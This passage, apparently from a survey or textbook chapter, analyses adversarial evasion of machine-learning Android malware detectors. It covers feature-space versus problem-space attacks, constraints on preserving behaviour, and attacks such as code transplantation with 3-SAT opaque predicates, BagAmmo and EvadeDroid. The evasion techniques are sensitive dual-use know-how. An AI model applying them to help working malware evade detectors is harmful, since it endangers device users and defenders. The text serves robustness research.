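**The mapping is neither invertible nor differentiable.** An edit to an app either adds a string to DREBIN's list or does not, so the matrix of derivatives in the formula above does not exist. According to *DroidBreaker*, the detection model itself is typically differentiable, but the steps that extract features and edit the app often are not. An attacker can therefore know which features would lower the score without knowing which edits would produce those features.

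Pierazzi and colleagues applied this scheme to eleven attacks, including their own. They classed none of the mappings as invertible, even for images, because they counted a network's internal features as the feature space. The attacks differed in whether the mapping was differentiable and in whether the edits had side effects:

| Target of the attack | Differentiable mapping | Side-effect features |
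|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and text | yes | none |
| Windows programs, with bytes added at the end | no | none |
| PDF files, Windows API calls, authorship of source code | no | almost none |
| JavaScript, Android apps with transplanted code | no | present |

Side effects and non-differentiable mappings are separate difficulties. For example, appending bytes to the end of a Windows program requires no changes elsewhere in the file, so this attack has no side effects even though its mapping is not differentiable.

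### Two optimisation problems

Pierazzi and colleagues state each kind of attack as an optimisation problem. Both use an attack objective $f_t(x)$ much like Carlini and Wagner's: the highest score among the other classes minus the score of $t$, the class that the attacker wants. It is negative when $t$ has the highest score. For the toy detector, the malware score can play the same role, since it is negative when the detector labels an app benign. A feature-space attack looks for the best change $\delta$ to the vector:

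$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ f_t(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta\models\Omega$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\Omega$ is the set of constraints on the vector. For an image, $\Omega$ might limit the distance between the old and new pixels. For an app, it might allow the attacker to add features but not remove them. The attack succeeds if $f_t(x+\delta^*)$ is below zero, or below a lower threshold if the attacker wants a safety margin.

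In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a sequence of edits $\mathbf{T}$ to the program $z$ itself:

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{T}\in\mathcal{T}}\ f_t\big(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbf{T}(z)\models\Gamma$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of edits that the attacker can make. $\Gamma$ includes this limit and also requires that the program keep its behaviour, look normal to a person and survive automatic clean-up. The features of the edited program are

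$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))=x+\delta^*+\eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. In the toy example, $\delta^*$ adds the library and the camera screen, and $\eta$ adds the network permission.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare $\eta$ to the projection step in methods such as projected gradient descent. Both return the attacker to a permitted point, but for programs no formula describes which points are permitted, and these points may form several disconnected regions. The attacker usually cannot calculate $\eta$ exactly in advance and has to find it by editing the program and extracting its features again.

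Aiming well past the decision boundary therefore helps the attacker. If the toy attacker had reached −0.5 in feature space, the network permission would have raised the score to −0.2, and the app would still have evaded the detector. Side effects can never lower the best score possible under $\Omega$, because that score is already the minimum. They can lower the score of a feature-space attack that stops just past the boundary, but the attacker cannot count on this.

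### When does an attack exist?

A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. Suppose that some sequence of edits fools the detector. Together, the edits change the feature vector by $\delta^\dagger$, so $f_t(x+\delta^\dagger)<0$. The edited program satisfies $\Gamma$, and every program that satisfies $\Gamma$ also satisfies $\Omega$, so $\delta^\dagger$ is itself a successful feature-space attack.

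This gives attackers and testers an easy first check. If the library and the camera screen in the toy example each had a weight of only −0.7, adding both would leave a score of 0.2. No feature-space attack would exist, so they would know without building an app that this detector would catch it.

The check is valid only if $\Omega$ allows every change that a real edit can cause. Suppose the library, now weighted at −0.7, also added a component with a weight of −0.6, and the attacker left it out of the calculation. The real app, with its network permission, would score 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1 and evade the detector, although the check had ruled out evasion. The theorem would still be true, but the attacker would have used the wrong $\Omega$.

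Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defence. A detector that resists the best feature-space attack when features can change independently also resists attacks that must respect dependencies between features. Berger and colleagues found that feature-space retraining gave poor protection, but the two results are consistent. Retraining on one kind of attack does not ensure that a detector resists the best one, and the attack used for retraining may not cover all the changes that real edits make.

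The existence of a feature-space attack does not guarantee a problem-space attack, as the toy example shows. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack does exist if a second condition also holds:

$$\{\,x+\delta\;:\;\delta\models\Omega\,\}\ \subseteq\ \{\,\varphi(z')\;:\;z'=\mathbf{T}(z),\ z'\models\Gamma\,\}$$

In words, for every permitted change to the vector, some valid sequence of edits produces exactly that change. This holds if the attacker can set each feature to any permitted value without affecting the others, because the attacker can then make the changes in $\delta^*$ one at a time. Images come close to this, since an attacker can change each pixel separately.

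An attack needs only one sequence of edits that produces $x+\delta^*$. The condition set by Pierazzi and colleagues requires a sequence for every permitted change, because the attacker may not know the one that produces $x+\delta^*$. An attack can therefore succeed even when the condition fails. The toy attacker cannot add the advertising library without the network permission, but can still evade the detector by adding the map library as well.

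Even if only some features can change independently, the attacker can search among those without worrying about side effects. In the toy example, the camera screen is such a feature, but adding it only lowers the score to 0.7.

*Phantomware* (2026), a study of how to generate training data for malware detectors, also stresses that a successful variant may not exist. One attack method may produce several evading variants of one malware sample and none of another. On DREBIN-style features, however, side effects have not protected detectors much. Li and colleagues report that side effects did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments on their refined version of DREBIN's feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues produced an evading version of every detected app that their editing tools could process. This is probably because DREBIN has thousands of features. If a side effect cancels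 part of one change, the attacker can add another benign feature, as the map library does in the toy example.

### Gradient-driven and problem-driven search

Neither theorem provides a method for finding the edits. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main strategies.

In a gradient-driven search, the attacker uses an approximate inverse of the feature mapping, which can be a catalogue of edits and the features each one changes. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of learned attacks and defences, explains that attackers on Android often collect pieces of code from benign apps and record the features each piece brings. They can then choose pieces whose features lower the score, insert them and check the finished app. For the toy detector, the catalogue would list the camera screen at −0.9 and the advertising library at −0.6, because the library also brings the network permission. Li and colleagues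 represent dependencies between features as a graph and add up the gradients of connected features before deciding whether to change them together.

In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts with random edits to the program and uses the detector's responses to choose further edits. Xu and colleagues' genetic algorithm for PDF files worked this way. An attack on models that identify the author of source code used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of edits and spends more effort on the promising ones. These methods do not need the model's gradient, so they also suit black-box attacks. Because they edit real programs, the extracted features already include any side effects. However, the attacker must build and test many variants.

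Both strategies can miss good combinations if they evaluate each edit separately. On the original toy app, the map library lowers the score by only 0.1, so a search that keeps just the strongest edits might discard it. But the map library becomes much more useful once the advertising library has added the network permission. An attacker can deal with this by recalculating the effect of every remaining edit after each step, or by testing combinations, but both take more time.

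Some attacks combine the two strategies. One attack on text classifiers used gradients to find the most important words when the model's internals were available. Otherwise, it removed each word in turn and measured how the score changed. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Zhao and colleagues that used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), guided by the detector's gradient, to select edits to real Android apps.

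## When does a changed program count as a successful attack?

A search through possible edits needs a rule for when to stop. A "benign" verdict is not enough, because a detector would also correctly label an empty file benign. McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022), in *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification in Cybersecurity and Intrusion Detection*, insist that an attack must keep its function while evading a classifier. They mostly discuss network traffic, where a packet that breaks the rules of its protocol may fool the classifier but never arrive, because firewalls reject malformed packets. Similarly, an operating system will not start a malformed program, but it does not check whether a program that starts still does its original job.

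### The four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues divide $\Gamma$, their conditions for a valid problem-space attack, into four parts: $\Gamma=\{\mathcal{T},\Upsilon,\Pi,\Lambda\}$.

The first part, $\mathcal{T}$, is the set of available transformations, the edits that the attacker can make automatically. For an image, these might be all changes that keep pixel values between 0 and 255. For a program, they might be limited to inserting API calls that have no effect. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Android apps only adds code, to avoid damaging the malicious part.

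The second constraint is preserved semantics: the edited program must behave like the original. $\Upsilon$ is a suite of automated tests, and both programs must give the same result on every one:

$$r_\tau(z)=r_\tau(\mathbf{T}(z))\quad\text{for all }\tau\in\Upsilon$$

Here $r_\tau(z)$ is the result of test $\tau$ on program $z$. A typical test gives both programs the same input and compares their outputs. An attacker who also wants to avoid suspicion during dynamic analysis can add a stricter test that requires both programs to execute the same sequence of instructions.

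The third requirement is plausibility. $\Pi$ is a set of manual tests in which a person decides whether the object looks like a normal member of its domain. Source code, for example, should look as if a programmer wrote it. Researchers have often asked experts to judge this, both for programs and for eyeglass frames designed to fool face recognition.

The fourth constraint concerns traces of the attack that a defender could find or remove without machine learning. If $A$ is a procedure that removes such traces, the edited program must pass through it unchanged:

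$$A(\mathbf{T}(z))=\mathbf{T}(z)$$

An attack on a program might leave traces such as dead code (code that can never run), undeclared variables or references to missing files. Images have the same problem, since a filter can remove some adversarial changes. McCarthy and colleagues mention adversarial images that stop working after blurring. Pierazzi and colleagues count only traces that the attack introduces, because the original app may already have contained some.

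The fourth constraint has had two names. The 2020 conference version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* calls it "robustness to preprocessing". The extended version (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) calls it "absent artifacts", as did an early draft. The first name emphasizes the defender's procedures, and the second emphasizes the edited program. Suppose an editing tool gives every class it inserts the same unusual prefix. A clean-up step that deletes unused code would leave these classes in place if the app uses them, so the attack is robust to that step. But a one-line rule could flag every app with the prefix, so the prefix is an artifact. Under either name, the attacker has to decide which clean-up steps or traces to consider.

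All four constraints leave such choices open. An empty test suite, for instance, would accept any program as equivalent to any other. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state each constraint explicitly, and found gaps when they applied this scheme to earlier work. An attack by Rosenberg and colleagues inserted API calls that had no effect, and dynamic analysis could remove them. The attack also left artifacts that were easy to detect without machine learning. Yang and colleagues did not specify which artifacts their Android attack avoids. Their edits could also change an app's behaviour considerably, which may explain why many of the edited apps failed. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their own attack to avoid these weaknesses, so the comparison favours it.

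How well an attacker must satisfy each constraint depends on the defense. Plausibility matters a great deal if an analyst will read the code, but much less if the attacker only has to evade an automatic scanner on a phone.

### Can anyone check that two programs behave the same?

Pierazzi and colleagues use tests to define when a change preserves a program's semantics, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

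Let $P$ be a program that does something visible, such as sending a text message, and let $Q$ be any program that needs no input. We remove all of $Q$'s output and give it its own memory, so that it cannot affect $P$. This does not change whether $Q$ halts. Let $R$ be the program that runs $Q$ and then $P$.

- If $Q$ halts, $R$ goes on to run $P$ and sends the message.
- If $Q$ never halts, $R$ never reaches $P$ and sends nothing.

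Apart from the delay, $R$ therefore behaves like $P$ exactly when $Q$ halts. If an algorithm could decide whether any two programs behave the same, we could use it on $R$ and $P$ to find out whether $Q$ halts. No algorithm can decide whether every $Q$ halts, so no algorithm can decide whether every pair of programs behaves the same.

For example, let $Q$ go through the odd numbers in order and stop at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The even number 6 has this property, because 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have neither found an odd example nor proved that none exists. If someone changed a malicious program to run this search first, nobody could currently say whether the changed program would ever do any harm on a computer with unlimited memory.

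Real computers have limited memory, so in principle an algorithm could go through every state a program can reach, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>, which is far too many to check in practice. Running time also matters. If $Q$ takes ten years to finish, $R$ is useless to a criminal, even though it is equivalent to $P$ by the argument above.

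The theorem still allows proofs that two particular programs behave the same. A programmer who adds a comment to source code can usually be certain that the program will work as before. Attackers choose their own edits, so they can restrict themselves to such edits. Undecidability causes more trouble for a search that tries arbitrary edits and for a researcher judging a program that someone else altered.

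### Substitutes for a proof

The easiest substitute for checking that each edited program still behaves the same is to allow only edits that should preserve behaviour by construction, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs. Nobody has to run the edited programs, so this works for thousands of files. But an edit that is usually safe can still break a particular program. Renaming a method breaks a program that looks up the method by name while running. Adding bytes to the end of a file can break some installers, which read data from the end of their own file, and some programs that refuse to start if their checksum has changed. The editing tool may also have bugs.

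Tests can catch many of these failures, but only for the inputs someone chose to test. A program that reads a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so 1,000 tests cover roughly one in 4.3 million of them. If malware acts only on a certain date, tests run on other days won't show whether the edit broke that behavior. Tests that check only whether an app installs and opens will also accept a version whose malicious part no longer works.

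Researchers can also run both programs in a sandbox and compare the recorded behaviour. This requires no tests written for the particular program, but it can find false differences and miss real ones. Two runs of the same program may differ because it picks random file names or because a server responds more slowly the second time. Running the original twice helps show how much of this variation is normal. Missed differences are harder to notice. If the malware detects the sandbox, or if its control server has shut down, the original and the edited version may both do nothing, and their records will match even if the edit has destroyed the malicious part.

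Human judges can assess whether a changed program looks plausible, but they are poor at checking its behaviour, since nobody can read two megabytes of machine code and confirm that it works as before. Their judgements also depend on what they see and what they expect. An app may look normal to a user who sees only its screens but suspicious to an analyst who decompiles it. People who know they are looking for tampering are likely to be more suspicious than an analyst doing routine work. Such problems have arisen in studies of renamed source code.

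Combining these methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, running a sample of the edited programs can reveal a bug in an edit that was supposed to be safe by construction. But adding a test suite to a sandbox comparison helps little if the tests run in the same sandbox and the malware stays inactive there.

### Why is there no pixel norm for programs?

Image researchers rarely need such checks, because a tight limit on pixel changes almost always preserves the correct label. A limit on changed features does not do the same for programs, as the toy example showed, but one might hope that a limit on changed bytes or edits would. The table gives rough, illustrative values for four changes to a malicious Android app that sends paid text messages:

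| Change | Edits | Bytes | DREBIN features | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse one comparison in the code | 1 | 1, plus checksums | 0 | may stop the messages |
| Remove the SMS permission | 1 | dozens | 1 or 2 | stops the messages |
| Declare 20 unused screens | 20 | thousands | 20 | none |
| Add a large unused picture | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | none |

An upper limit on any of the three counts would block one of the harmless changes or allow one of the damaging ones. The picture changes the most bytes and the screens change the most features, but the malware works as before in both cases. Reversing a comparison is the smallest change by every count, yet it could make the app send messages only when it should not.

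The counts also depend on the counting method. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte moves by one position. A position-by-position comparison then counts nearly the whole file as changed, while a comparison that allows for insertions counts one change. Renaming a variable that appears 200 times can count as one edit or as 200. Feature counts also vary between detectors.

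A change can be small but unrealistic. McCarthy and colleagues describe an earlier survey that considered JSMA, a gradient-based attack, the most realistic of the methods it compared because it alters fewer features. By this standard, removing the SMS permission would be a very realistic attack, even though it disables the malware. *Domain Constraints in Feature Space* (Bostani, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead calls an adversarial example realizable if it satisfies the domain constraints of Android malware, which are rules about which combinations of features can occur together. The paper argues that defenders need such examples to make detectors more robust in the real world. Network data has similar constraints. For instance, adding a single TCP flag to a record of UDP traffic is a tiny change, but it makes the record invalid because UDP is a different protocol without those flags.

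Distances are still useful for other purposes. The number of edits can measure an attacker's effort, as Lowd and Meek's weighted sum did for spam. File size can also affect plausibility, since an app many times larger than similar benign apps might attract attention. Pierazzi and colleagues give program size as an example of a constraint that may be impossible to enforce in feature space.

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that pixel norms are also poor proxies for human perception. Suppose a 100 × 100 image has columns that alternate between black and white. Shifting the pattern sideways by one column changes every pixel by the maximum amount, so the $L_\infty$ distance is 1 and the $L_2$ distance is 100, yet the two images look almost the same to a person. By contrast, adding about ten dark pixels can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, which changes the correct label, but the $L_2$ distance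 is at most about 3.2.

If the limit on distance is small enough, nearly every image within it keeps its correct label. Most experiments on images need only this, even though a norm measures similarity poorly and the limit therefore excludes many harmless changes. A small limit gives no such guarantee for programs, because changing even a single bit can stop a program from working.

### Code that never runs

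An attacker can add API calls that are common in benign apps to a part of the malware that never runs. This preserves the program's semantics because the malware behaves as before, but whether the attack works depends on the detector. DREBIN also counts calls in unused code, so the added calls can lower the app's malware score. They don't affect a detector that uses a record of the running app, because the record doesn't include calls that never run.

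The attack can also fail the fourth constraint, because compilers and analysis tools routinely delete obvious dead code, such as instructions that follow an unconditional return. They cannot find all dead code, for the same reason that they cannot always compare two programs: code placed after $Q$ is dead exactly when $Q$ never halts. An attacker can therefore hide dead code behind a condition that is always false but hard to analyse. A defender could delete everything that did not run during a test, but this would also remove legitimate code for rare situations. An app with hundreds of strange conditions might also look suspicious, in which case the conditions themselves are artifacts.

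An altered app can therefore be a valid attack on a detector that reads files unchanged but not on one that removes dead code first. A reported success rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which clean-up the detector performs.

### Packing and ordinary obfuscation

Packing is a harder case. A packed program behaves as before once it has unpacked itself, and it can look plausible because packers have legitimate uses. If the defender can unpack the file before classifying it, the packing fails the fourth constraint. Otherwise, packing can satisfy all four. But the program's author may have packed it only to get past signature scanners or human analysts, not to fool a machine-learning model.

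Ordinary obfuscation is meant to hinder people who read a program, while an adversarial change is meant to mislead a model. The same change can serve both purposes, and the file does not show which one its author intended. For example, one developer could pack a program to prevent copying, and another could use the same packer on the same program to evade a model and get an identical file.

Researchers can instead ask whether the choice of edits depended on the model, through its gradient, its outputs or a surrogate. This criterion is narrower than purpose because it excludes someone who packs malware guessing that this will evade a model, but never queries one. However, an experiment can control it. Suppose a detector catches 100 malicious files. Packing them with default settings gets 60 past the detector, and packing them with settings chosen using the model's outputs gets 75 past it.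 The attack success rate with the chosen settings is 75%, but choosing them accounts for only 15 of the 75 evasions.

Packing benign files in the same way also helps. If the detector then gives nearly all packed files the same verdict, it is probably reacting to the packer and can no longer distinguish the programs inside. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation in their attack because it might make the apps more suspicious.

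### A malicious part inside a benign app

Most of the attacks described so far start with malware and add benign material. An attacker can also start with a benign game and insert malicious code, as in the doctored game that sends paid text messages. The insertion changes the correct label from benign to malicious, even if a detector still labels the game benign. The doctored game is not an adversarial example relative to the original, because the definition requires the correct label to stay the same.

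A game with malicious code added can be an adversarial example when compared with the malicious code. Suppose the detector recognised that code as malware when it was part of a small app. Moving the code into the game is then like adding a very large amount of benign material to the small app. The correct label is "malicious" before and after, and only the detector's output changes. Tests for preserved semantics then have to check that the malicious function still works. They should also check that the game works if the attacker needs people to keep playing it.

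Pierazzi and colleagues say that their method would also work in this direction, but they did not try it because they would have needed a dataset that marks which lines of each app are malicious. The experiment would also need a baseline for its success rate. If the malicious code never existed as a separate app that the detector caught, the attack has no earlier correct verdict to overturn. When the detector then misses a game containing that code, the miss may be an ordinary detection error, unless the attacker chose that game because it would mislead the model.

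### Malware that does half its former work

Suppose the malicious app from the toy example sends paid text messages and also texts the phone's contact list to a criminal. The attacker removes the code that reads the contacts and the permission for it, which lowers the app's score from 1.6 to 0.8. Adding the camera screen lowers the score to −0.1, and the detector labels the app benign.

The edited app still steals money through paid text messages, so the correct label is still "malicious" and the detector is wrong. This makes the app an adversarial example, even though the edits changed its semantics by stopping the theft of the contact list. A test suite that checks only the text messages would miss this change. McCarthy and colleagues require an attack to keep its function, but whether this one does depends on which function the attacker cares about. An attacker who earns nearly all their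 income from the paid messages may accept losing the contact list to evade the detector, but for a spy who wanted only the contacts, the attack has failed.

The choice of standard can greatly change an attack's reported success rate. Suppose an attack alters 100 malicious apps that a detector had caught, and the detector labels all 100 altered versions benign. In tests, 70 do everything they did before, 20 still send paid messages but no longer steal contacts, and 10 crash as soon as they start. The success rate is 100% if evasion is the only requirement, 90% if the app must still be malicious, and 70% if it must keep all its former behaviour.

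## How are classifiers of Android apps attacked?

Most attacks on Android detectors mainly add material to an app, which leaves its malicious code unchanged. The first attacks added single lines to the manifest. Later researchers found weaknesses in this approach and began editing the app's code, often by inserting working code from benign apps.

### Extra lines in the manifest

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted a gradient attack from image research. They knew of no public detector that applied a neural network to static features, so they trained their own on the DREBIN dataset. The attack could only add features, and only the roughly 234,000 (out of 545,333) that come from the manifest. Each takes one extra line, which they argued does not interfere with what the app does. At each step the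 attack chooses the feature

$$i^*=\arg\max_{j\in I,\ x_j=0}\ \frac{\partial F_0(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

where $F_0(x)$ is the network's probability that the app is benign and $I$ is the set of manifest features. The attack switches this feature on, recomputes the gradient and repeats. It stops when the network labels the app benign, when it has added 20 features, or when no remaining feature has a positive gradient. The limit of 20 keeps a typical altered app within the normal range, since malicious apps in the dataset have 62 features on average.

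Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks. The success rate ranged from 35% to 84% across networks, and the average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8. A small difference in training had a large effect on two networks with identical layers. The attack succeeded on 56% of samples when malware made up 40% of each training batch, and on 84% when it made up 50%. The published version, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues' *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), reports a single success rate of 63%. Networks that read only the manifest were easier to fool, with success rates of up to 99%, presumably because the attacker could then add any feature that the detector used.

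*Android HIV* (2018) objects that this attack targeted only neural networks and might fail against other models, such as random forests and support vector machines. DREBIN itself uses a support vector machine. Pierazzi and colleagues add that a defender can detect permissions that no code uses and declared components that do not exist. Some manifest lines also change an app's behaviour, so Pierazzi and colleagues excluded such lines from their own attack. For example, a line that offers the app as a PDF reader makes Android suggest it whenever the user opens a PDF.

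### Changing when and where malware acts

In *Malware Detection in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Yang, Kong and colleagues argued that attacks computed only on feature vectors might crash the malware or disable its malicious part. Their method edits the app's compiled code. It describes each malicious behaviour by the sensitive resource it uses and by its context, meaning what triggers the behaviour, which part of the app contains it and which conditions control it. The attack keeps the resource and changes the context.

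Yang and colleagues chose new contexts in two ways. They compared related malware samples, arranged them in a family tree and collected the kinds of changes that malware authors had already made. They also looked for contexts that occur in both malware and benign apps, since a detector cannot use these to tell the two apart. Neither method requires knowledge of the target detector.

One of their examples is DougaLeaker, malware that sends a phone's identity and number by text message between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. The original starts this process when the user opens the app, and it sends the message from a background service. In the edited version, the process starts when the user presses a button, and the code is part of a visible screen. The malware still steals the same data, but only if the user presses the button, so its behaviour has changed.

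To keep the edited apps working, Yang and colleagues discarded edits that could affect other parts of the app, then tested whether the app still ran and kept its malicious behaviour. They report that the variants often evaded detection in an evaluation with 1,917 malicious and 1,935 benign apps. However, apps often broke after more than ten feature changes. This is a serious limit, because evading the hardened detector described below takes more than 50 changes on average, according to Pierazzi and colleagues.

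*Android HIV* also edited compiled code, and it attacked both DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector that summarises which groups of functions call which others. For each pair of groups, MaMaDroid computes the share of calls from group $A$ that go to group $B$:

$$p_{AB}=\frac{n_{AB}}{\sum_C n_{AC}}$$

Here $n_{AB}$ is the number of calls from $A$ to $B$. Suppose 8 of the 10 calls from $A$ go to $B$, so $p_{AB}=0.8$. If the attacker adds 30 calls from $A$ to other groups, $p_{AB}$ falls to 8/40 = 0.2, although every original call is still there. An attacker who only adds code can therefore lower some of MaMaDroid's features, which is impossible with DREBIN's binary features. The attack used a surrogate model to choose its changes, and it reduced the detection rate from 96% to 1% for MaMaDroid and from 97% to 1% for DREBIN.

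### Transplanting code from benign apps

Pierazzi and colleagues wanted an attack that could make many changes to an app without breaking it or leaving obvious traces. They inserted code from benign "donor" apps into malware, with safeguards to ensure that the new code would never run. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, including its training data and weights.

The attack begins with the detector's most benign features, which are those with the most negative weights. Suppose one of them is a screen in a benign game. The attack copies the line that opens the screen along with the code that line needs, because the line alone would call something that does not exist in the malware. It follows the code forward from that line to collect the screen and the classes the screen needs, and backward to collect the statements that prepare the call's parameters. Together, these form a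 "gadget", a piece of real code that contains the wanted feature.

A gadget also brings other features, some of which may look malicious. To measure these side effects in advance, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted each gadget into a nearly empty app and extracted the features of the result. They discarded gadgets whose total effect would raise the malware score. They collected up to five gadgets for each of the 500 most benign features, for a total of at most 2,500.

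For a malicious app with features $x$, the effect of gadget $j$ on a linear detector's score is

$$\Delta_j(x)=\sum_{i:\ r_{j,i}=1,\ x_i=0} w_i$$

where $r_j$ lists the gadget's features and $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The sum leaves out features that the app already has, because adding them again changes nothing. The attack sorts the gadgets by this effect and selects them one after another until the predicted score is low enough. It then inserts them all at once and runs the detector on the finished app.

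Early experiments tended to add too many permissions. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore let each gadget add at most one new permission, and none that Android's documentation lists as dangerous. Choosing the gadgets took almost no time, and inserting them usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000.

The attack places each gadget behind a condition that is always false when the app runs. To keep analysis tools from deleting the gadgets as dead code, it bases these conditions on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical requirements can all be true together. Random cases with enough requirements almost never have a solution, but large ones can be very hard to solve, which makes it hard for a tool to prove that the condition is always false. All 100 million conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues tested were false. They also confirmed that the optimiser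 of Soot, a standard program-analysis tool, removed none of the inserted code.

The main reason to think the malware still works is that the attack keeps the original code and adds only code that does not run. Pierazzi and colleagues also installed and started each edited app in an emulator. They call this a smoke test because it could show that an app was badly damaged but could not check everything the app does.

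### Sec-SVM, the hardened detector

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two linear detectors, both using DREBIN's features. One was DREBIN's usual support vector machine. The other was Sec-SVM, which Demontis and colleagues had proposed in 2017 to make evasion harder. An ordinary support vector machine can rely heavily on a few features, so an attacker may need only a few changes. Sec-SVM limits the size of every weight:

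$$|w_i|\le k\quad\text{for every feature } i$$

Adding one feature can then lower the score by at most $k$, so an attacker must add at least $s/k$ features to bring an app's score from $s$ to zero. If the score is 2 and $k$ is 0.25, the attacker must add at least eight features. Without the limit, two features with weights of −1 would be enough.

The limit also makes the detector less accurate, because some features are much more informative than others. Pierazzi and colleagues chose $k$ so that a standard measure of accuracy across all thresholds would fall by no more than 2%. (They give $k$ as 0.25 in the main text and 0.2 in the appendix.) The loss was much larger at the threshold they used. The ordinary detector caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). A lower threshold would catch more malware but could cause more false alarms.

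The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 152,632 were benign and 17,625 malicious. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many anti-virus scanners on a file. An app counted as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it and benign if none did. Pierazzi and colleagues discarded apps flagged by one to three scanners, so the dataset excludes many of the most ambiguous cases. They divided the apps at random, not by date, to avoid confusing the effect of the attack with concept drift.

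The attack had two versions. One stopped as soon as the app's score crossed the threshold, and the other continued until the score was similar to those of typical benign apps. Both versions reportedly fooled both detectors every time the editing tool managed to produce an app.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but the apps that evaded it differed little from those that evaded the ordinary detector. Pierazzi and colleagues compared statistics of the finished apps with those of benign apps and found that most of the finished apps had ordinary values. One gadget can add many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the original evaluation of Sec-SVM, which used this measure, overestimated the detector's robustness.

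### What does the 100% leave out?

The 100% excludes every app on which the editing tool failed. Pierazzi and colleagues report how often the tool, which they built on a research program called FlowDroid, finished without an error. They give percentages but not the number of apps. The last two columns below apply those percentages to the number of malicious apps that each detector originally caught:

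| Detector | Target of the attack | Apps caught before the attack | Edited without tool errors | Evading apps, approx. | Apps left out, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | just past the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5% | 4,770 | 560 |
| Ordinary | typical benign score | 5,330 | 85.0% | 4,530 | 800 |
| Sec-SVM | just past the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4% | 3,300 | 810 |
| Sec-SVM | typical benign score | 4,108 | 73.3% | 3,010 | 1,100 |

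If apps that the tool could not edit count as failed attacks, the success rate is between 73.3% and 89.5%. This is the better estimate of what an attacker would have achieved with this tool. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that the failures came from bugs, such as the tool's inability to write large app files for some older versions of Android, and do not show a theoretical limit on the attack. They also say they had collected enough gadgets to create an evading version of all the malware in their experiments. A better tool would therefore probably succeed on many of the excluded apps, though confirming this would require building the modified apps.

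The failures do not appear to be random, since they became more common when the attack needed more changes. They were most common for Sec-SVM when the attacker aimed for a typical benign score. Leaving them out hides a modest practical benefit of hardening, because having to insert more code gives an imperfect tool more chances to fail. But this benefit would shrink as the tool improved, and Sec-SVM missed about 1,200 more malicious apps than the ordinary detector even before any attack.

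### Detectors that read call graphs

DREBIN may be an easy target because it only checks whether each string is present. Other detectors, such as MaMaDroid, use the app's call graph, in which each function is a node and each call is a link from one function to another. A call graph shows more of a program's structure than a list of strings does, so it might be harder to manipulate.

HRAT, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2021, was designed to attack detectors that use an app's function call graph. It can add a function, remove one, add a call or redirect a call through another function. Each change to the graph corresponds to a change in the app's code, so the attacker does not have to search for an app that matches an altered graph. For example, the attacker can remove a function but keep its behavior by copying its contents into the functions that call it. HRAT uses the detector's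 gradient and reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of changes.

In tests using more than 30,000 apps, HRAT succeeded on over 90% of the graphs it altered, and on up to 100% of real apps in most settings. It assumes the attacker knows a great deal about the detector. It also removes and redirects existing code, so a faulty edit could damage the malware, a risk that attacks that only add to an app usually avoid.

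BagAmmo, an attack from 2023, needs less information. The attacker sees only the detector's verdicts and does not know how finely it groups functions. A detector that records individual functions can distinguish calls to two functions in the same package, but one that records only packages cannot. BagAmmo tests several levels of detail in parallel and gradually favours the one that best explains the detector's responses.

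BagAmmo only adds calls, and it places them inside error-handling code where they never run, to try to preserve the malware's behaviour. Its designers reported an average success rate above 99.9% against MaMaDroid and two other graph-based methods, using more than 44,000 apps and 32 trained models. Call graphs therefore offer little protection if the detector also counts calls that never run.

### Attacks that rely on queries

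EvadeDroid, a black-box attack by Bostani and Moonsamy, also transplants code from benign apps. It extracts pieces of code from benign apps whose low-level instructions resemble those of malware. It then adds pieces to a malicious app step by step, using the detector's responses to decide which to keep. The attack can work whether the detector returns scores or only verdicts.

In tests on 1,000 malicious apps, EvadeDroid evaded five research detectors, including DREBIN, Sec-SVM and MaMaDroid, between 80% and 95% of the time, using one to nine queries per app. It also evaded five commercial anti-virus products 79% of the time on average. These rates are lower than the 100% reported for transplantation with full knowledge of the detector, but the two experiments used different apps and different rules for counting success, so the difference doesn't show how much that knowledge helps. EvadeDroid's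 results show that hiding a detector's weights is a weak defence if attackers can query it even a few times.

AdvDroidZero (2023) assumes even less, as the attacker does not know the detector's features, parameters or training data. The attack arranges possible edits in a tree so that similar edits are close together. If an edit helps, the attack becomes more likely to try related ones; otherwise it turns to other branches. This saves queries because the result of one edit provides information about many others. In the paper's experiments, the attack worked against several research detectors and commercial anti-virus products.

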